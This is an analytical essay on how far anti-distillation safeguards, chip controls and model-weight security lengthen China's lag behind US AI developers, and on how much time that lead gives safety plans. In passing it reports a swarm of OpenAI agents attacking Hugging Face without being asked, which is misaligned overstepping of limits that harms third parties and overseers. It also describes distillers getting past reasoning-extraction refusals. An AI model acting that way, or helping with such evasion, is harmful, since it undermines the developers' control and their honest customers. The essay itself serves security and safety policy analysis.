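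Another approach is to hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it also limited how new developer accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. These measures affect honest customers too, because they can't check the full reasoning behind an answer and some developers lose flexibility.

*The Distillation Game* found that a model can still learn something from summaries of another model's reasoning. Anthropic's blocks on requests for hidden reasoning also sometimes fail. One Chinese company made more than 12,000 such requests, and Claude rejected the vast majority, but the few that succeeded were enough for the company to launch a larger campaign.

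*DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences against distillation on three benchmarks. Some slightly changed a model's answers, some planted material in them meant to harm any model trained on them, and some restricted what the model gave out. Most offered limited protection even against the simplest attacker, and the paper concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient.

Altering a model's answers to hinder distillation can make them worse for every paying customer. *Caliber* (2026) adds noise to the scores that some services return for each possible answer. Even a lot of noise can leave an answer scored 95% ahead of one scored 5%, but a little can reverse the order of answers scored 52% and 48%, giving an honest customer the wrong one. *Caliber* aims to let a company choose how much accuracy to give up, using one curve that fitted every type of model it tested. This is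 less useful for chatbots, whose customers usually see only text.

*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's written reasoning so that it stays useful to readers but is less effective for training a copy. A company can then show the original reasoning to authorised users and the edited version to everyone else. A company that could reliably tell the two groups apart would already have solved much of the detection problem. The paper suggests that companies may need to combine such edits with shared monitoring of how people use their models.

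### What the US government has done

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai, the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

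The government came closer to acting in June. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In its letter to the senators that month, Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that it does business in the United States, so Washington has some power over it. Uren thinks penalties on named companies are the most promising deterrent but doubts that the administration would risk relations with China to impose them.

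On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, and in September the security agencies published their joint advisory. The chip bills before Congress in December cover hardware and access to it, and would not punish distillation.

An advisory can help American companies recognise the same suspicious accounts, but it doesn't make copying more expensive for a company that has already decided to do it. A threat of sanctions might, if the company sells abroad and believes the threat, though Moonshot and DeepSeek apparently kept distilling after July. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, says both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra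 for their October releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The claim rests on unnamed people with direct knowledge.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US licence requirement cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, far more completely than any anti-distillation rule had done. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the requirement at the end of June, and access returned on 1 July.

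The stated reason was that the models might help hackers, so this was not an anti-distillation policy. But it shows how denying access to a model would affect followers. Uren thinks it probably would have prevented Chinese companies from distilling the two models, though only because nobody else could use them either.

A company waiting to copy Fable 5 lost at most 19 days, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Alibaba's campaign to distill Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Z.ai's campaign to distill Opus 4.8 both ran during these months. Withholding the newest model therefore denies a follower only what it could not learn from the previous one.

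Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading AI company should now seek guaranteed access, pool their own resources and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a longer ban could have sent customers to the companies it was meant to hold back. It would also have reduced the income Anthropic uses to buy compute.

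Giving a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview from April, has fewer drawbacks because the company never promised it to everyone. Anthropic says it has not observed anyone trying to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so restricted release seems to protect the model itself.

Followers can still catch up in a particular skill without access to the leading model. In late September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The warning is a competitor's judgement, and the two models may still be far apart in general ability.

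### The delay to GLM-5.5

The best evidence that safeguards have slowed a Chinese developer is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

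This is better evidence than a general complaint because it includes a specific model, a planned date and a cause. A person familiar with Moonshot also told Reuters that safeguards had slowed that company's work, so the account doesn't depend on Z.ai alone. Both companies are independent laboratories, which should suffer most from losing access to a stronger model.

But only one unnamed person blamed the safeguards for Z.ai's delay, and people who have missed a deadline have a reason to blame foreign restrictions. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on, and large training runs often take longer than planned.

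The chip rule that took effect on 19 November is another possible cause. It probably doesn't explain the missed November date, because existing data centres had until February 2027 to obtain licences, though some may have cut back their Chinese customers early. Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, and Reuters's source blamed the rule only for a possible delay beyond that.

The release of GLM-5.5 moved from November to the end of December, a delay of one to two months, and the source blamed the safeguards for only part of it. The lag of the best Chinese model would grow by the full delay only if GLM-5.5 would have been the best Chinese model on its release. Chinese developers also kept releasing other models, including Moonshot's K3.1 Pro in October and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

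### Moving to less protected models

Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the same Reuters report. The latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes. OpenAI had publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September.

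According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking requests, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Z.ai employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged that those had weaker safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Distillers can also switch models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

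How much safeguards slow distillers depends mostly on the best model that remains easy to copy. If that model is two months behind the best protected one, strong safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic delay a distiller by at most about two months, and only in the part of its progress that comes from distillation. The delay could be shorter, since the strongest model isn't always the best one to distill from.

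The October report about GPT-6 Astra and the November report that safeguards had slowed Moonshot could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Moonshot would have collected the answers for its October model earlier, and OpenAI may have tightened its defences afterwards. The safeguards may also have made copying slower and more expensive without stopping it.

American companies could close some of these gaps by acting together. Just Security, a publication on national security law, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed extraction attempts in February, so Google was a target well before Moonshot's reported switch. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. But each company's safeguards burden its own honest customers, while all the leading American companies benefit if a Chinese rival falls behind. A company may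 therefore protect its models less than the group would want.

### Whether the lag has grown

The evidence is far from a measurement of the rules' effect. It is uncertain whether they reduced the supply of answers for distillation, because Anthropic's counts rose, grey-market access stayed cheap and Moonshot found substitutes. GLM-5.5, the model most clearly linked to the safeguards, was not yet available to test in late November.

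As a rough judgement, the rules had added between zero and one month to the best Chinese model's lag by early December 2026. They could add more if Google, Meta and the other American developers protected their models as well as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The most they could add is the time distillation saves the followers, probably a few months, minus whatever the followers could recover by using other teacher models.

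The next Chinese releases will be a better test, although the chip rule will affect them too. Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If the chip rule is the main obstacle, Moonshot should slow down much more than Z.ai. If Z.ai slows down just as much, the safeguards become a more likely cause.

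## What protecting model weights prevents, and why its effect is hard to measure

Researchers have not measured any increase in rivals' lag from better security at AI companies, and they may never be able to tell whether there has been one. There is no confirmed public case of a rival stealing the weights of a leading American model. But a single theft could erase the lead in a day, so security may be worth paying for even if it has no visible benefit in most years.

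### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a model's weights file has the model itself, while a distiller gets only a partial copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids those costs and needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which an engineer might infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a trillion tokens would have cost under $5 million.

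The owner also can't switch off a stolen copy on someone else's machines or stop the thief from removing its safeguards, whereas it can close a distiller's account.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs the chips to serve millions of customers or run thousands of automated researchers. The weights also reveal fairly little about how to build the next model, because they don't include the training data or the failed experiments. An expert could recover some design choices from them, though, so theft could also transfer a little of the developer's research.

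### Stolen secrets and hired staff

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion RAND study, examines the theft of methods. It argues that some methods are worth more than any single model because a developer can apply them to every later model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no new model to use, but could have improved each model they trained afterwards. They would still have needed chips, data and good engineers.

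Learning the leader's methods six months late adds about 3.4 months to a follower's lag if the leader is also adding chips quickly, according to the formula that relates compute to lag. A spy who passed on every new method immediately would remove that delay for as long as the spying lasted. A single stolen method would usually remove much less, since others may discover it independently or replace it with something better.

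Engineers' knowledge of a former employer's work starts going out of date the day they leave, whereas a spy who stays in the job keeps learning.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen research secrets | Hired staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | A finished model | None until the next training run | None until the next training run |
| Later gain | Some clues to the design | Better methods for later models | Judgement about what works and what fails |
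| Still needed | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and engineers | Chips and data |
| Loses value when | The leader builds a better model | Others find the method or a better one | The field moves on after they leave |
| How much security helps | A lot | Less | Very little |

Weights are easier to protect than research secrets because the file is huge and few people need to read all of it. If the hardware around a two-terabyte model limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying the file would take 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice. A research secret may fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated getting such secrets through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Staff also give secrets away by accident, in conversation or at conferences.

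The main way to protect a method is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. This makes research harder, because engineers can't use or improve a method they aren't allowed to see. At the highest levels of security, protecting methods could also mean government-style vetting and limits on travel and remote work. A company might therefore reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its methods.

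### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorted defences into five levels according to the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
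| 3 | Cybercrime gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Requirements still in development |

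The top two levels both cover attacks by states because states put more effort into some targets than others. Level 4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and Level 5 covers the few to which it assigns its best people and tools. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for Level 5, describes these attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

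The levels are based largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of AI companies. The interviewees agreed fairly well about what criminals can do but much less about what states can do. The top two levels, which matter most for China's lag, are therefore the least well supported.

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers a company can stop, so a company whose security stays the same can fall to a lower level as attackers improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best AI model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. AI should help defenders too, but only if they find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

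### Where the leading companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), according to a Financial Times report from early December, summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

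*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, which relied on two unnamed people for the rating.

Anthropic's own documents support a similar conclusion. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added security measures meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its security was still not good enough for models that capable, and said that no other frontier developer met the standard either. It also said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so a rating slightly below that level is plausible.

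In *Security*, an older talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that companies do not publish this information.

Much of the companies' visible effort goes into stopping insiders and spies who pose as job applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and said in its filing to go public that people using false identities had applied for jobs.

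Reaching level 4 would be expensive. Rosen says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and limit what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. She also wants the government to give them classified information about threats. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

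### Known losses and their effect on the lag

The clearest example of lost weights is the leak of Meta's Llama in March 2023. Meta had given the model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put a copy online. RAND describes Llama as one of the most capable models of its time, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 that same month, and no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024. The leak therefore did not visibly help China catch up with the frontier. It did let hobbyists and small companies build on a good model about four months before Meta openly released Llama 2 in July 2023.

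RAND says there was arguably a second such case in January 2024, when the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked model was an older one, and GPT-4 was already ten months old, so this leak also left the frontier lag unchanged.

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen details might have saved a rival some experiments, but nobody has shown that a rival received them.

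In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre systems while secretly working with companies in China. The files could help a company run a large computing cluster more efficiently, but they did not contain a frontier model, and there is no public evidence that they improved a Chinese model.

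Two security incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses but led to no known loss of weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Claude.

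No known loss of model weights has measurably shortened the lag, but neither of the leaked models was at the frontier. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a well-funded rival took the weights of the newest model.

### A worked example

Suppose a follower's own models are always eight months behind the leader's. Once a year, the follower steals the leader's newest model and can run it the same day, but can't improve it. The lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month every month until it reaches eight, when the follower's own models have caught up with the stolen one. It stays at eight for the four months until the next theft.

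During the first eight months the lag averages four, so the average over the year is

(8 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 12 = 64 / 12 ≈ 5.3 months

With a theft every six months, the lag climbs from zero to six and then drops back to zero, so it averages three. For a lead of L months and a theft every T months, the general formula is

average lag = L − L² / (2T) if T is at least L, and T / 2 if it is shorter

The table changes one assumption at a time from the yearly theft.

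| Assumption | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| No theft | 8.0 |
| One theft a year | 5.3 |
| A theft every six months | 3.0 |
| The thief needs three months to start using the model | 7.0 |
| The thief improves the model at half the leader's speed | 3.0 |
| The lead is four months instead of eight | 3.3, down from 4.0 without theft |

The damage from theft depends as much on the thief's ability to improve a stolen model as on the number of thefts. One theft a year by a thief that can improve the model at half the leader's speed does as much damage as two a year by a thief that can't improve it at all.

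One theft of model weights a year shortens an eight-month lead by 2.7 months but a four-month lead by only 0.7 months. If chip controls and anti-distillation rules lengthen the lead, weak security will therefore cancel more of that gain.

The example probably understates the danger in one respect, because it counts only released models. A thief could also steal an unreleased model from the leader. If that model were four months from release, the thief would be four months ahead of the public frontier.

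### Why the effect leaves no trace

Thefts are irregular, so suppose there is a 30% chance of one in any year and better security reduces it to 10%. A theft lowers the average lag over the next year by 2.7 months, so better security adds 0.2 × 2.7, or about half a month, to that lag on average. That is far less than the smallest change a before-and-after comparison could reliably detect, which is roughly four months.

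Counting thefts isn't a reliable way to measure the effect of protecting weights, because successful thefts may stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most state-backed intruders also go undetected for years. OpenAI knew about its 2023 breach, but the public didn't learn of it until more than a year later.

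A lack of publicly known thefts is therefore weak evidence that a company's weights are secure. If thieves succeed in one year out of ten and every theft becomes known, the chance of seeing none in four years is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If they succeed three times as often but only a third of thefts become known, the chance is still 66%.

Failed attempts to steal weights are also a poor measure of security. A company may never learn that an attacker looked at its defences and gave up. Better monitoring can also increase the number of known incidents, so a company that reports many breaches may be safer than one that reports none.

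Stolen weights might not be detectable from the follower's models. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model for its own work and never release anything. A developer could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, and the result would look much like a model distilled from outputs collected through ordinary accounts.

A policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) classifies unauthorised copying of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If companies had to report such incidents, governments could at least count the thefts that companies detect.

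Like fire insurance, security costs money in most years when nothing happens, so its average gain can look poor. If stricter security slowed the leader's research by 5%, the leader would lose 0.6 months of progress a year, slightly more than the half-month gain described above. The argument for accepting that loss is that a theft could eliminate the whole lead at once, perhaps just when the leader was relying on it.

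### Whether theft makes the lead an illusion

Parrack calls the American lead on AI "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. He doubts that the companies can keep out state hackers without help, and suggests that slowing down would give them time to improve their security. He also gives the main counterargument, that the more durable American advantage is in compute.

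Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. In the year after a theft, the American laboratory would make 12 months of progress and the Chinese laboratory would make 12 / 1.9, or about 6.3, so the lag would be back to nearly six months. The United States could also run about nine times as many copies of the model as China could.

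The reply is convincing for a single theft, though the estimate of research speed is rough. The reply may even understate how quickly the leader would regain its lead, because the stolen weights would not include the leader's newest methods.

The reply is much weaker if the thief can return. A follower that steals every new model can never fall further behind than the time between thefts, no matter how many chips the leader has, and the leader ends up paying for both sides' research. Repeated theft is a realistic danger because intruders often stay hidden for years. If it happened, it would be fair to call the American lead in capability "illusory", though the lead in compute would remain.

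Abiri (2025) argues more broadly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads in AI disappear within months because capabilities spread quickly. He cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, though such percentages don't convert into months of lag. If leads are naturally short, a theft removes fewer months of lead, as the four-month example shows.

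A shortage of compute also does little to limit uses that need only a few copies of a model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A criminal group or smaller state that stole a model could not become a frontier developer, but it could still use the model for hacking.

The theft of some secrets would do harm without affecting the lag. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt data. A state that stole those discoveries might be able to read other countries' encrypted data even if its AI models had not improved.

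## Whether the policies can buy enough time for safety

The current lead over China is long enough for the smallest safety plans, which require two to nine months, but probably too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. The same lead would allow a longer slowdown if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, because slowing American developers would then slow Chinese developers too.

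### What a month of lead is worth

AI progress has sped up, so a lead of a given number of months now represents a larger difference in ability. The evaluation group METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. A leader eight months ahead is therefore about 2.2 doublings ahead (8 / 3.6) and can handle tasks about 4.7 times as long as the follower can.

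The table compares this with METR's earlier estimates, including the two in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January.

| METR estimate | Doubling time | Task length ratio, four-month lead | Task length ratio, eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| January 2026, whole record | 196 days | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

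A forum post about the January update, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, or more than three working days. A follower eight months behind on the same trend would manage tasks of about six hours. At the 2025 pace of progress, the same lag would have left it at about 12 hours.

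The wider gap gives safety researchers no extra days. If outside evaluators need two months to test a model, the frontier's time horizon grows by about half in that time, compared with a fifth at the 2025 pace. AI tools may also speed up safety research, but nobody has shown that they speed it up as much as they speed up capabilities research.

METR also studied how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the change. At twice the speed, an eight-month lead covers as much progress as 16 months did before. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

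An eight-month lag would shrink to four months if both sides doubled their speed, but it would grow if only the leader sped up. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, suspects that the American lead has begun to grow in this way, because American companies are further along in recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). He cites the latest Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th. But he notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version, and Artificial Analysis had just added harder and more private tests. Most of the fall in rank therefore comes from the change of tests. The new scores may still be a better guide to the present gap, since private tests are harder to train towards.

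### How much time safety plans call for

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political support they would have. His Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that lets everyone slow down for about ten years. Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government treats a longer American lead as a top security priority, which gives one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company that is willing to use up its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D the leading company won't slow down, and a handful of concerned employees do what they can.

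The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a variant of Plan A called "Domestic-first Plan A", in which American companies slow down together without a deal with China. The slowdown can continue only as long as China does not catch up.

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this pacing does not mean halting training.

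Amodei's urgency comes partly from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His November essay proposed legislation including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

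In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined that export controls had put the United States two years ahead, and suggested spending perhaps six months of that lead on safety. The same proportion of an eight-month lead would be two months.

| Plan | Who slows down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Everyone, by agreement | About 10 years |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | American companies, with government help | 1–3 years |
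| Greenblatt's Plan C | One leading company | 2–9 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | Nobody | None |
| Domestic-first Plan A | American companies together | As long as China stays behind |
| Amodei, 2026 | Companies in democracies, then everyone | An extra 1–2 years |
| Amodei, ChinaTalk interview | American companies | 6 months of a 2-year lead |

Chinese models trail by four to eight months. Chip controls probably account for three to five of those months, and anti-distillation rules for at most about one. Better protection of model weights adds perhaps half a month on average. The present lead would therefore cover most of Plan C's range, largely because of the chip controls, but not Plan B.

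Even Plan C requires the leading company to be ahead of every developer that would not slow down, including American ones. On the index that 祁 cites, Anthropic's best model scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. All three policies aim mainly at China, so they do little to lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The American companies could use their shared lead over China only if they slowed down together, and Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

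### What happens to the lead when the leader slows down

This comparison assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed while American ones slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks, espionage, researchers returning home, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models.

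A simple model captures the argument. Let r be the leader's speed as a fraction of its full speed, h the homegrown part of the follower's speed, and d the part that depends on the leader. Then

follower's speed = h + d × r

If h + d = 1, the follower keeps pace with a leader at full speed and the lead stays the same. If the leader slows down, the follower gains h + d × r − r months of progress on it every month, and a lead of L months lasts

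L / (h + d × r − r) months

Suppose the leader has an eight-month lead and halves its speed, so r = 0.5. If Chinese progress is half homegrown and half derived from the leader's, the follower moves at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It closes the gap by a quarter of a month every month, so the lead lasts 32 months. A fully homegrown follower would not slow down and would catch up in 16 months.

Safety researchers gain less time than the lead lasts, because the leader is still making progress. Over 32 months at half speed, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at full speed, so slowing down gives it 16 extra months. Against the homegrown follower, it gets eight extra months.

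| Follower | h | d | Follower's speed | Lead lasts (months) | Extra time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully homegrown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Half derived | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 | 16 |
| Half derived, with half of that part blocked | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 64 | 32 |
| Half derived, with all of that part blocked | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Does not shrink | No limit |
| Fully derived | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Does not shrink | No limit |

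When h + d = 1, the extra time is L / h, however much the leader slows down. A larger slowdown only uses up the lead sooner. A lead of four to eight months therefore gives four to eight extra months against a follower that makes all its own progress, and eight to 16 against one that gets half its progress from the leader. The upper half of the second range would meet the lower end of Amodei's request.

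The newsletter essay *America First* considers the extreme case, in which Chinese progress depends entirely on American progress, so the United States could slow down alone without being overtaken. It notes an apparent tension between warning that China would race ahead during a pause and complaining that China's models copy American ones. In the model, both claims can be partly true. A follower with h = 0.5 would gain on a slowed leader, but only half as fast as one that needed no help.

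tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and it looks easier to fix than the other American contributions. The model supports them in one respect. Blocking half of the derived part doubles the extra time from 16 months to 32, far more than the few months that distillation takes off the ordinary lag. But d also includes espionage, purchased tasks and the work of returning researchers, so stopping distillation would not bring it to zero.

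Smuggled chips come from American designs, but they would not arrive any more slowly if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their research, so they belong with h when predicting the effect of a slowdown. Export controls therefore act mainly on h, and anti-distillation rules mainly on d. Protecting weights and research secrets also reduces d, and it prevents a thief from wiping out L all at once.

The model probably overstates how quickly a slowdown would reach the followers. At the start, Chinese developers would still have eight months' worth of American progress to learn from, and they could go on distilling released models at the usual rate. If the derived part of their progress continued at full speed until they caught up, they would not slow down at all, and the lead would last 16 months instead of 32. The actual figure is likely to lie between those two. Once level, the half-derived follower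 would have little left to copy and would move at 0.5, the same speed as the leader, so it would not pull ahead.

Nobody has measured h or d. The estimates of how much distillation shortens the lag are for a leader moving at full speed. The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was too short to show how Chinese laboratories would fare without new American models. If American safeguards slow Moonshot and Z.ai substantially, that will suggest that d is large.

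### Slowing down without losing the compute advantage

Parrack's essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that the American advantage in compute makes pacing affordable.

Parrack relies on his estimate that 3.5 times the compute gives a leading American laboratory about 1.9 times the research speed of its Chinese counterpart. The speed-up is smaller than the compute ratio because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, which limits how much work researchers can do in parallel. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

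An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% (1 / 3.5) of its compute and spend the other 71% on safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, or 57% of its total, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. In the slowed-leader model, a speed ratio of 1.9 corresponds to an h of 0.53 (1 / 1.9) for a follower that gets nothing from the leader, which is close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

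Parrack adds that pacing may not slow developers much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. That is plausible, but one company's problems in one year don't show that a slower schedule would have prevented them.

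Compute also determines how many AI workers each country can run. Parrack argues that the ninefold national advantage in compute would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, even if both countries' models were equally good. A year earlier, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China's small share of the world's compute is enough to train a competitive model, but that it limits how widely China can experiment and deploy AI and leaves fewer resources to reinvest in the next round.

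One of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. CSIS thinks the important factor is how concentrated the compute is, since China needs only one laboratory that can match American capabilities. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, a laboratory with half of China's chips would have had about 950,000 H100-equivalents for research, compared with about 850,000 at OpenAI.

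These figures conflict with Parrack's claim that, if China put half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. The claim holds only if the Chinese half is spread over many companies. Pooling it would be hard, because the chips are of many kinds and belong to companies that need them for their own customers. OpenAI's stock of compute was also growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, its research share would reach 3.4 million by the end of 2026, well above China's entire stock a year earlier. Pooling is therefore most dangerous if the United States limits its laboratories' growth in compute and China does not.

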